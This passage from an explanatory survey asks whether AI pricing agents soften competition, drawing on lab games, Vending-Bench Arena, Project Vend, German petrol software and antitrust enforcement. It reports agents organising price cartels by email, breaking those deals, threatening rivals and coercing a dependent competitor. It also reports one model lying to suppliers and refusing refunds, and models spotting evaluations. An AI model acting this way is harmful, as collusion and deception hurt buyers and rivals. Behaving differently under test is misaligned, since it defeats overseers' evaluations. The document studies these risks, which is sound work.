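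Yao and colleagues interpret this as retaliation. Most of the increase, from 22.5 to 28.1, is what any seller would do once it stopped restricting its output, and only the last 1.9 units go beyond self-interest. Those units cost the agent less than half a percent of its profit and bring its output to 30, the equilibrium quantity it had started from. The agent's response in the next step does look like conditional cooperation. When the researchers forced the first seller down to 15, the other returned to 22.5, although producing 37.5 would have earned it more that round. But the paper doesn't make clear which prompt the agents had in this run.

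In markets with more than two sellers, agents cooperated only when they could see each seller's quantity. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though only the total affects the price. This limits how far the cooperative results apply, because a firm in a real commodity market often learns the price long before it learns what each competitor produced, if it ever does.

### Which industries set quantities first?

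The Cournot game best fits markets where output is hard to change once chosen and the price adjusts until that output sells. Lin and colleagues cite studies that found Cournot-like competition in crude oil, coal and the Nordic wholesale electricity market. Mines and oil fields fit the game well, but their owners make their largest decisions years apart.

Airlines choose their routes and aircraft months ahead and then change fares constantly. A language model that set fares would be competing on price with a limited number of seats. Only a model that planned the schedule would be choosing quantities, much as firms do in a Cournot game. If an airline revised its schedule twice a year, 50 rounds would take 25 years, so how quickly agents learn in these experiments would matter little in practice.

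Electricity is more promising because many power markets run at least daily, but generators usually submit prices for blocks of output instead of just a quantity. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated this kind of bidding with four generators and found that some learned to keep profits high in ways that suggest tacit collusion. Their agents used reinforcement learning and were not language models.

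Home batteries may be a closer match to the Cournot game, because software that decided when to discharge one would be choosing a quantity. Eschenbaum and Greber, in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, model households with solar panels and batteries that trade on a platform where the selling price falls as total exports rise. In the model, the households hold back supply and underuse their batteries to keep the price up.

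There is little sign that language models make these decisions yet. Yao and colleagues write that language models are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings, but the works they cite appear to be research papers on energy operations and price prediction, not records of plants in service. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, found that language-model bidders in a simulation completed more trades in the early rounds than a simple learning program did. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, uses real data from Australia's electricity market to study competitors that buy bidding algorithms from the same suppliers. Firms there evidently let software bid for them, but that software may not contain a language model.

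## Simulated and real shops run by agents

The agents in the small games only choose one or two prices or quantities each period. They never have to find a supplier, answer a complaint or write to a competitor. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated business in which agents do all of this. It also worked with Anthropic to put an agent in charge of a real shop. Agents in the simulation formed price cartels by email, while the main pricing mistake of the agent in the real shop was charging too little.

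### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers on the internet, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can arrive late, and customers write to demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model.

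Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade goods and transfer money, but Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own final balance. In a July 2026 round, according to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were writing to other AIs but not which models, because every agent used a human name.

Arena differs from the standard pricing game in two ways that matter for collusion. Arena agents can discuss prices openly, while agents in the standard game can communicate only through their prices. Arena agents also know that the year will end, while nobody tells agents in the standard game when the game will end. In theory, the known end should prevent collusion among agents that care only about money, even if they can talk, because no court will enforce their agreements.

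### A cartel by email

Claude Opus 4.6 played the Arena in February 2026 against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It recruited all three into a price agreement, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Opus 4.6, includes a message in which the agent told a competitor that it and another seller were aligning on $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and asked, "Would you be willing to price similarly? It benefits us all." When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent.

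The prompt may have encouraged the cartel. It tells the agent that the only measure of its success is its bank balance after a year, and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic calls this wording unusually direct and isn't certain how much it contributed, but advises developers to be careful with such instructions. P1, the prompt that led to high prices in the silent games, also makes profit the top priority, but it does not tell the agent to do what it takes. Neither account of the cartel gives the number of games in which one formed, so the result shows that this model can organize a cartel on its own initiative but not how often it does.

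*Andon Labs*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a later prompt warning that only the most profitable agents would continue operating after the year. The warning makes an agent's rank matter as well as its profit. This gives the agent a reason to weaken its rivals, whereas a cartel that raises everybody's profit equally would not improve its rank. An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices.

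### Explicit agreements and silent games

The Arena cartels are explicit coordination, not tacit collusion. The sellers proposed prices to each other and agreed on them. A manager who sent the same email to a competitor would give investigators the kind of evidence competition law was designed for. The silent games are worrying because they produce no such email. Whether or not a cartel forms in an Arena game, the result therefore neither replicates nor contradicts the finding of Fish and colleagues. An agent that turns down every invitation to fix prices could still set a high price and wait for its rivals to follow.

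In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wondered whether anyone would report it for collusion and called what it was doing "tacit price coordination". It then sent a message agreeing to the arrangement, which made the coordination explicit. It raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also warned a competitor by email that it and another seller had far deeper reserves, so the competitor would run out of money first in a price war. This was a clear threat of retaliation, whereas the silent games offered only indirect evidence of one. The email does not show whether the agent would have carried out the threat.

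Buyers also don't necessarily pay the price that sellers agree on. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost the sellers $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or a disqualification, although it had broken the agreement first. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

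Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, which gave the seller a clear reason to cut its price. If three sellers had been sharing the buyers equally and the cheapest one now took them all, the one-cent cut would have lowered its margin by 1.5 percent and tripled its sales. Inc. Russia reports that over the six games of that round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. Counting cartels by their messages would therefore overstate the harm to buyers, as it would have with the Gemini sellers in the Brazilian experiment.

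### Newer models

Reports on four Arena rounds from 2026 give very different pictures:

| Round | Models | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | not given | Opus 4.6 organized one with all its rivals |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 initiated all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
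| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | none |

For the June round, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose coordination, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination. It finished last in the Arena despite arranging the cartels.

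The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to put down to chance. If cartels were equally likely in both rounds, the chance that all six would fall in Opus 5's games and none in Opus 5.5's four would be only about 1 in 200. But the rivals also changed, which may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed the first agreement of the July round. Opus 5.5's own decisions are better evidence. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It still lied to suppliers about what it had paid elsewhere and refused refunds to customers, so it was not honest in general.

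Four games are too few to show that the problem is solved. A group of models that formed a cartel in half its games would still form none in four games about 6 percent of the time. But the September result shows that a model can pursue only a higher bank balance without fixing prices. It also shows how quickly a claim about "Claude" can go out of date, since Andon Labs tested Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only two months apart.

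Anthropic ran its own experiment with several agents in the summer of 2026. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, an article on the Norwegian technology site digi.no, reports that this test of how well agents cooperate led to price cooperation and sabotage. This fits the Arena results from the same months. If the agents could send each other messages, the price cooperation may have been another explicit cartel, which would add less to the evidence on silent pricing.

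### A real shop without a rival

After the simulation, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the vending business with real goods and customers in Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in early 2025 under the name Claudius. According to a prompt quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office chat system and change prices.

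Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, sold goods below cost, handed out discounts and lost money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that it invented an account with the payment service Venmo. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that mischievous employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

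Anthropic made many changes at once for the second phase, which it described in December 2025. *Project Vend*, a news summary, lists newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), tools for tracking customers and stock, a second agent acting as chief executive, and an expansion to three locations. After the chief executive agent was added, the shopkeeper agent gave about 80 percent fewer discounts, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal mistakes. It is unclear from these reports which change helped most.

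A version in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, which also had a second agent as chief executive, started with $1,000 and did worse. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

People did part of the work in these shops. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents running the company's seven office machines decide what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge, and Andon Labs staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Anthropic's staff also replaced the model and redesigned the controls between the phases, much as a firm would do with an agent that was losing money.

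None of these accounts describes a rival pricing agent, so Claudius had nobody to collude with. Project Vend is closer to the single-seller test that GPT-4 passed, but GPT-4 worked from a clean record of prices and profits, with demand set by a formula. Claudius had a messier task, with different products, special orders and, above all, customers who could talk to it and ask for discounts.

This is a reason to expect some deployed pricing agents to charge less than the small games suggest. But it applies mainly to agents that negotiate with buyers, and Anthropic's employees were unusual customers who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper's limits. The second phase also suggests the effect may not last, because a firm that finds its agent giving away money will restrict the discounts. Correcting that mistake can raise average prices a lot without any collusion.

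### When a model suspects a test

Arena agents often write as if the business isn't real. For example, Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" when it planned its work. A model that treats its actions as harmless may behave differently from one that treats its customers as real, so the measured rate of collusion could be too high or too low.

Suppose a model believes in a share $r$ of its games that it is in a test. In those games it colludes at a rate $c_T$, and in the others, where it believes the business is real, at a rate $c_R$. The experimenter observes

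$$c=r\,c_T+(1-r)\,c_R,$$

which differs from $c_R$, the rate that matters for real markets, by $r(c_T-c_R)$. Take Fable 5's 9 cartels in 12 runs, a rate of 75 percent, and suppose it suspected a test in half of them. If it colluded in every run it thought was a test, it colluded in only half of those it thought were real. If it colluded in half of the runs it thought were tests, it colluded in all of the others. And if it always suspected a test, the experiment contains no information about $c_R$ at all.

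A model that suspects it is in a simulation may be more or less willing to collude, and the models' written reasoning includes examples of both. A model may treat collusion as a harmless move in a game, like bluffing in poker. In one case, Opus 4.8 argued that the simulation allowed messages about prices, and went ahead. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. But a model may also suspect that somebody is checking its ethics, or expect a hidden penalty. Opus 4.8 turned down another agreement because collusion was "probably against the rules". In a single run, Fable 5 first ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later pursued it as "market stabilization". These passages show that the suspicion enters the models' reasoning, but not that it changed their decisions.

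Searching transcripts for words like "simulation" would miss much of the suspicion. Anthropic publishes tests of Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which looked at sabotage of research and not at pricing:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a possible evaluation unprompted | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 80% | 72% | 62% |
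| Recognizes a single test conversation | 45.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned least often that it might be in a test, but was the best at spotting tests when the institute asked. The figures for pairs are easier to interpret because guessing would give 50 percent, whereas the figures for single conversations depend on how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that an early version of the same model often remarked on being in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it would learn little from the results about how the model behaves elsewhere.

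Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, considers the Arena results relevant despite the artificial setting. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. This is a good reason not to dismiss the cartels, but it doesn't help estimate how common they would be outside the simulation.

The silent pricing games have the same problem. Prompting a model hundreds of times to price an unnamed product hardly resembles running a shop. The bias may be smaller there, because charging a high price is less obviously wrong than proposing a cartel, so suspecting a test is less likely to make the model behave more ethically than usual or treat misbehaviour as permitted. Anthropic's report includes experiments that suppress a model's internal representations of being in a test, and researchers could use the same method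 on an open-weight pricing agent. The direction of any change in its prices would show whether suspicion of a test raises or lowers them.

### Was $2.15 a high price?

A floor of $2.15 on a bottle that costs $1.50 is a markup of 43 percent. This would count as competitive in the standard logit duopoly, where the one-shot Nash price is 47 percent above cost. If the cheapest seller takes every buyer, however, the Nash price is close to cost, and the same markup would be far above it. Arena customers seem closer to the second case, but the published descriptions give no demand formula for calculating the Nash price. Opus 4.8's 34 percent price increase is also ambiguous. It is slightly more than the 31 percent increase from the Nash price to the joint-profit price in the logit duopoly, but it could also have been a recovery from a price war.

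Final balances don't solve the problem, because they also reflect how well an agent buys. The three sellers in the September round averaged about $8,850 without any cartel. The three in the July round kept making agreements but averaged about $5,870, based on the balances TechFeed reports. The single-player scores can't be used as monopoly profits either. If three colluding sellers divided one monopolist's customers, each would earn roughly a third of the monopolist's profit, yet the September models ended their Arena games with 73 to 88 percent of their single-player balances.

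Andon Labs could still measure how communication affects prices by running the same games with messages switched off and comparing average prices. This comparison wouldn't require knowing the Nash price. The main obstacle is cost. A single-player year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5. If a seller in the Arena costs about the same, running 21 games in each condition, with three GPT-6 Sol sellers per game, would cost about $13,000, compared with roughly $640 for the 21 duopoly runs with GPT-5.2.

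In a real shop, the researcher doesn't know the demand formula and can't replay the year with one thing changed. Sales may also be too few to estimate demand. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise their own businesses and sell to real customers. The 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total while losing money.

Added realism therefore reveals conduct that the small games do not allow, such as wholesale discounts that depend on the buyer's retail prices, but it removes the benchmarks researchers need to call a price supracompetitive. A design in between could keep more of both the realism and the benchmarks. The agents would buy stock, hold cash and send messages as in the Arena, but each day's sales would come from the logit formula, and every wholesaler would charge the same fixed price. As long as nobody ran out of stock, the one-shot Nash and joint-profit prices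 would equal those of the standard game. Researchers could then add bargaining, shortages and refunds one at a time.

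## Evidence from real markets and deployed pricing systems

Economists can't observe a real shop's one-shot Nash price, so those who study pricing software in the field usually compare sellers' prices before and after they adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for German petrol stations. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The result is evidence about automated pricing in general, since the software was not a language model. Some companies use language models to help set prices, but in the best-documented cases a person makes the final decision.

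### Which stations had the software?

German fuel stations must report each new price to a government unit within a minute. Websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers, and rival stations can see them too. An earlier draft with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used prices at 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

Suppliers say little about how the software works, but their advertising mentions neural networks. The software takes in a station's own prices, sales and costs, along with competitors' prices, weather and traffic. It became widely available in Germany in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. One supplier said that 80 to 90 percent of station owners don't customize the software or interfere with it.

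Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, and even the list of suppliers is uncertain. A trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i was selling its product in Germany from the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from the prices themselves. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, summarize the final version of the method in an article that shares the study's title:

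1. For each station, measure how many times a day it changes its price, how fast it responds to competitors, and how strongly its price reacts to crude oil shocks and to local weather.
2. For each of these four measures, find the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behaviour.
3. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fall within four weeks of each other.

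About 20 percent of stations met this test. Two breaks close together are weak evidence that any single station adopted the software, because roughly a quarter of stations would have two within four weeks by chance if each measure's sharpest break fell in a random week of the three years. The timing is more convincing, since most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just when the software was reaching the market. Random labelling mistakes would also make adopters and non-adopters look more alike, so they can't easily explain why margins rose only where every station had adopted.

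### Selection and the effect on margins

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. A capable manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins, or a station might buy it because a new competitor is hurting its business. Simply comparing the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of the software.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using brands' decisions. A brand's headquarters can pay part of the cost of new technology and train the staff, which makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever the local conditions. Headquarters' decisions aren't public either, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy, and estimated the effect only from the part of adoption that this share predicts. The method fails if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way when it introduced the software.

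On average, adoption raised margins by 9 percent in the 2021 draft and by about 15 percent in the final version, which identified adopters differently. The draft gives the clearest breakdown by type of market:

| Market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

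Clark and Ershov estimate the increase at almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted. Ershov gave a figure of 30 percent in a July 2024 talk announced by MSI (2024), a marketing research institute. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than the pattern.

A 38 percent increase in margin is a much smaller percentage increase in price. With sales tax, drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre, which would be under 3 percent of a pump price of 1.40 euros. In the standard logit duopoly, moving from the Nash price to the joint-profit price raises the margin by 96 percent. But the experiments measure increases from the competitive benchmark, while the petrol study measures them from what stations charged before. German authorities had introduced the reporting rule partly because they were worried about tacit collusion, so margins may already have been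 above the competitive level.

### Did the stations collude?

The software could have raised margins just by helping each station predict demand better. To see why this doesn't fit the results, let $m_k$ be the average change in a two-station market's margin when $k$ of the stations adopt. If each adopter simply became better at pricing, one adopter would produce half the change that two produce, and

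$$m_2-2m_1+m_0$$

would be zero. This remains true if each station follows the other's price in a fixed proportion. On the draft's figures, measured against markets without adopters, the expression comes to 3.2 cents. The absence of an effect at stations without local competitors points the same way. The software seems to have changed how stations competed.

Explanations other than collusion are still possible. The draft cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which competition between pricing algorithms raises prices without collusion, and work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which algorithms make correlated mistakes. The researchers also couldn't see whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier might have been using both stations' data, which is a different problem from two independent programs learning to keep prices up. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities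 take a census of the software for this reason.

The stations' reactions are the best evidence of retaliation. Once both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this may be because the researchers used faster responses to competitors as one of the signs of adoption, but that would affect responses to increases as well as cuts. A seller that cared only about current profit would also follow its rival in both directions, so the asymmetry is more informative than the regression coefficients from the GPT-4 experiment.

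Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues see this as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut, much as Q-learning programs do in simulations. The delay is a poor guide to language models, which in most experiments either reach high prices within a few hundred periods or never reach them. But it suggests that a six-month field study could miss the effect of software that takes longer to raise prices.

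### Repricing tools on Amazon

On Amazon, many merchants use much simpler software. A merchant typically chooses a minimum price, a maximum price and an amount by which to undercut the cheapest competitor, and the tool sets the price accordingly. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that merchants who started using such tools lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

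So automation initially helped buyers, as one would expect from software that undercuts. Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price wars. Suppose two tools undercut each other by 10 cents at a time, from $20 down to one merchant's minimum of $15. If that merchant's tool returns to $20, the rival's tool, which is set only to price slightly lower, rises to $19.90 and the descent starts again. Neither tool learns or plans ahead. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. A market that went through the average fall and then this rise would end up almost exactly at its original price.

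In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, a language-model agent got a seller that followed an undercutting rule to raise its price. The Amazon data make it more plausible that this could happen outside the laboratory, but they can't show that language models would adopt such a strategy with real customers, because a company designed the strategy used on Amazon and a merchant switched it on.

Musolff's model predicts that average prices over such a cycle equal the monopoly price and that cycling could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. When the data were collected, though, cycling was still rare, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. This was a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all Amazon products with automated prices. Merchants also chose when to start using the software, and if some did so because a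 price war was already coming, part of the initial fall in prices would have happened anyway.

### How widespread is AI pricing?

The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* acknowledges that there is no direct data on how many firms use AI to set prices. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026) therefore uses job adverts, counting a firm as an adopter if it posts an advert that requires AI skills and contains the word "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010.

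This is good evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't measure the share of prices that AI sets. A large firm might advertise one such job and then use the resulting system to price a million products, while a small shop that subscribes to a pricing service advertises none. According to the Kansas City Fed (2026), Deloitte has the most adverts, but it is a consultancy and presumably does much of this work for clients. JPMorgan Chase is seventh, and a bank may well be hiring people to price loans or securities. The measure also doesn't separate language models from other kinds of AI, and for most of the period it covers, firms couldn't yet buy access to a capable language model.

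The same regional Federal Reserve Bank reports that a 1 percentage point rise in the share of a firm's pricing jobs that involve AI predicts cumulative growth of over 1 percent in sales, nearly 3 percent in employment and 0.3 percent in markups. The markup figure may not reflect the effect of AI on prices, because employment grew faster than sales, which looks more like firms hiring in every department than like firms profiting from better pricing. A higher markup also doesn't show whether competitors were pricing less aggressively.

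### A language model that suggests second-hand prices

Alibaba's Xianyu is a Chinese marketplace where individuals sell used goods. In *LLP*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that suggests prices to millions of Xianyu sellers every day. The seller uploads photos and a description, and the system searches the previous 90 days of listings for similar items. The model compares these with the new item, including details such as a phone's battery health, and proposes a price. The seller can accept it with one click or change it.

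The model doesn't try to maximize profit. During the last stage of training it received a reward for each suggestion,

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\left(\frac{\hat p-p}{p}\right)^2}\times\text{recall},$$

where $\hat p$ is the suggested price, $p$ is the price the seller actually listed, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for errors, and recall is the share of the truly comparable items that the model cited. A suggestion 20 percent too high costs the model as much as one 20 percent too low, so nothing in this formula favours high prices. A filter withholds suggestions when the model is too uncertain.

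Wang and colleagues report that the "static adoption rate", the share of suggestions within 20 percent of the seller's own price, rose from 40 to 72 percent. This doesn't directly measure how often sellers accepted the suggestions. In a ten-day test on the platform, total sales value rose by 0.7 percent and the rate at which views led to purchases rose by 1.4 percent. If the number of views stayed the same, the average sale was worth about 0.7 percent less. That might reflect slightly lower prices or a shift towards cheaper goods, but there is no sign that the suggestions made buyers pay more.

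Tacit collusion like that in the pricing games is unlikely here. Most sellers of a used phone don't meet the same rival again, so they can't punish a price cut. Having one model advise every seller creates a different risk. If sellers accept a suggestion that is slightly too high, their listings may become the comparisons for the next suggestion, and the error could persist without collusion. The system partly guards against this by using only listings that attract many clicks as comparisons, since overpriced items probably don't attract many.

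### Does a language model set Delta's fares?

Delta became the best-known example of AI pricing in 2025, after three senators wrote to the airline about its work with the Israeli company Fetcherr. In their U.S. Senate letter, they cited a plan to use the technology on 20 percent of Delta's domestic network by the end of that year, and said that it would set fares for individual customers. Delta (2025) denied that the tool sets such fares, replying that it uses aggregated data to recommend fares and that analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". Delta files fares publicly several times a day.

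Fetcherr's system is evidently not a language model. The company calls it a Large Market Model, which Skift (2024) warns readers not to confuse with a large language model. Fetcherr's chief AI officer told Silk, in *Uri Yerushalmi of Fetcherr on how its AI tools suggest fares*, that it uses the same techniques as ChatGPT but different training data. Fetcherr's *The Market Model* lists airline pricing and inventory data, along with live information on competitors, among the system's inputs. So a finding about how GPT-4 responds to a phrase in its prompt doesn't carry over to Delta.

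Customers also seem to give the system different amounts of freedom. On Fetcherr's website, a Virgin Atlantic manager says that optimal prices are "automatically in the market every day", which sounds less like a recommendation that an analyst reviews first. A testimonial is weak evidence of how an airline works, but it is a reason not to assume that Delta's description applies to every customer. Skift also names Azul, Royal Air Maroc and WestJet among the airlines working with Fetcherr. If two competitors on the same route used the system, they would be in a similar position to two petrol stations that get their pricing software from the same supplier.

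### Price changes that wait for approval

Anthropic's *Commerce agent* is a free design that merchants and the software companies that serve them can use to build a language-model agent that helps with pricing. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* introduced it in September 2026. The merchant's agent reads sales, stock and pricing data and can recommend a new price, with a preview of the margin. The software checks the proposal against limits such as a maximum price move, shows it to the operator, and checks the limits again before applying the change. It applies the change only after a person presses a button or confirms outside the conversation, so typing "approved" in the chat has no effect.

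The published examples use fictional shops, so the design is evidence of what Anthropic recommends, not of what merchants do. A merchant could loosen the limits or connect a feed of competitors' prices, which the guide doesn't describe.

| System | Language model? | Who decides | How often prices change | Rivals' prices | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard experiment | Yes | The model | Every period | All visible, without error | Price ceiling stated in the prompt |
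| German petrol software | No | Mostly the software | During the day | Public within a minute | Owners can set goals or a minimum price |
| Xianyu | Yes | The seller | Suggestion when an item is listed | Similar recent listings | Uncertain suggestions withheld |
| Delta with Fetcherr, 2025 | No | Analysts | Several times a day | Live competitor data | Analysts adjust recommendations |
| Anthropic's design | Yes | The merchant's operator | When the operator approves | No feed described | Maximum price move and other caps |

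The petrol software has the most in common with the standard experiment, although it isn't a language model. Anthropic's design and Xianyu do use language models, but both leave the decision to a person. Claudius, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, could change prices itself but had no rival pricing agent.

Requiring human approval makes a difference only if people sometimes refuse. An operator who sees a preview showing a higher margin has little reason to reject it, and if most station owners leave their software alone, busy shopkeepers may well approve whatever they are shown. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, participants who could override a program's recommendations did not end up with higher prices, but they had no other work to do.

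Requiring a merchant to approve price changes may slow collusion, but it doesn't make it impossible. Even if the merchant took a week to answer a price cut, a daily discount factor of 0.87 would be enough to sustain the joint-profit price in the standard duopoly, and ordinary firms are far more patient than that. A cap on the size of price changes has a similarly modest effect. With a 5 percent cap, an agent could move from the Nash price to the joint-profit price in six approved steps. The cap would, however, stop an agent from making a single absurd change, the kind of error that occurred in several of the experiments.

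### Data for a field study

To find out whether language models soften competition in a real market, researchers would need to know more than the prices that customers see:

- the date on which each seller, including each rival, began using an agent
- the model snapshot, prompt and data feed in use on each date
- the price the agent recommended and the price the firm charged
- unit costs and sales

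A supplier of pricing agents would have most of this in its logs. Researchers could use those logs to repeat the petrol study's comparison of markets with no adopters, one and two, without guessing who had adopted. If changes in margin had a standard deviation of 20 percent across markets, they would need about 190 markets of each type to detect a value of 10 percent for $m_2-2m_1+m_0$ with 80 percent power.

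Ideally the supplier would introduce the agent in random order, but a supplier that gave its product to both competitors in a market to see whether prices rose would risk a lawsuit. Model retirements are a safer alternative. When OpenAI shuts down a snapshot, every firm using it has to switch by the same date, for reasons unrelated to conditions in the firm's own market. Researchers could compare prices before and after the switch in markets where both sellers, one or neither had relied on that snapshot. Some firms would switch early, so the logs would need to record the date each firm switched.

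A merchant could also test for retaliation directly by cutting the price of some randomly chosen products for a day and recording whether rivals follow. Laboratory experiments use the same kind of forced price cut, and many shops already run temporary discounts.

### How authorities have used the experiments

Authorities have so far treated laboratory results mainly as a reason to keep watching. Clark and Ershov describe a 2018 report by Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition. The commission called for more monitoring and suggested that, if evidence of harm emerged, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that the law might need to change if there were further evidence of algorithms coordinating "of their own accord". Both reports came before the experiments with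 language models. In Brazil, Neves and Bussmann ran their experiment inside the competition authority.

The US Justice Department has concentrated on agreements and shared data. On May 14, 2026, Glad, the official in charge of its criminal antitrust enforcement, directly addressed prices generated by language models in a speech titled *Old Crime, New Code*. The body of the speech mentions no laboratory experiment. Its main example is two competitors that feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations. Glad said the antitrust analysis begins where each understood that its data would shape the other's prices, and located intent in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

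In the civil cases Glad described, the outcome depended largely on whether competitors had agreed with each other. A court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing claim over rental software to proceed, while courts dismissed two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. The department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic data. A similar rule would not affect a German petrol station whose software reads a nearby competitor's price from a public website. The silent pricing games involve neither an agreement among competitors nor confidential data.
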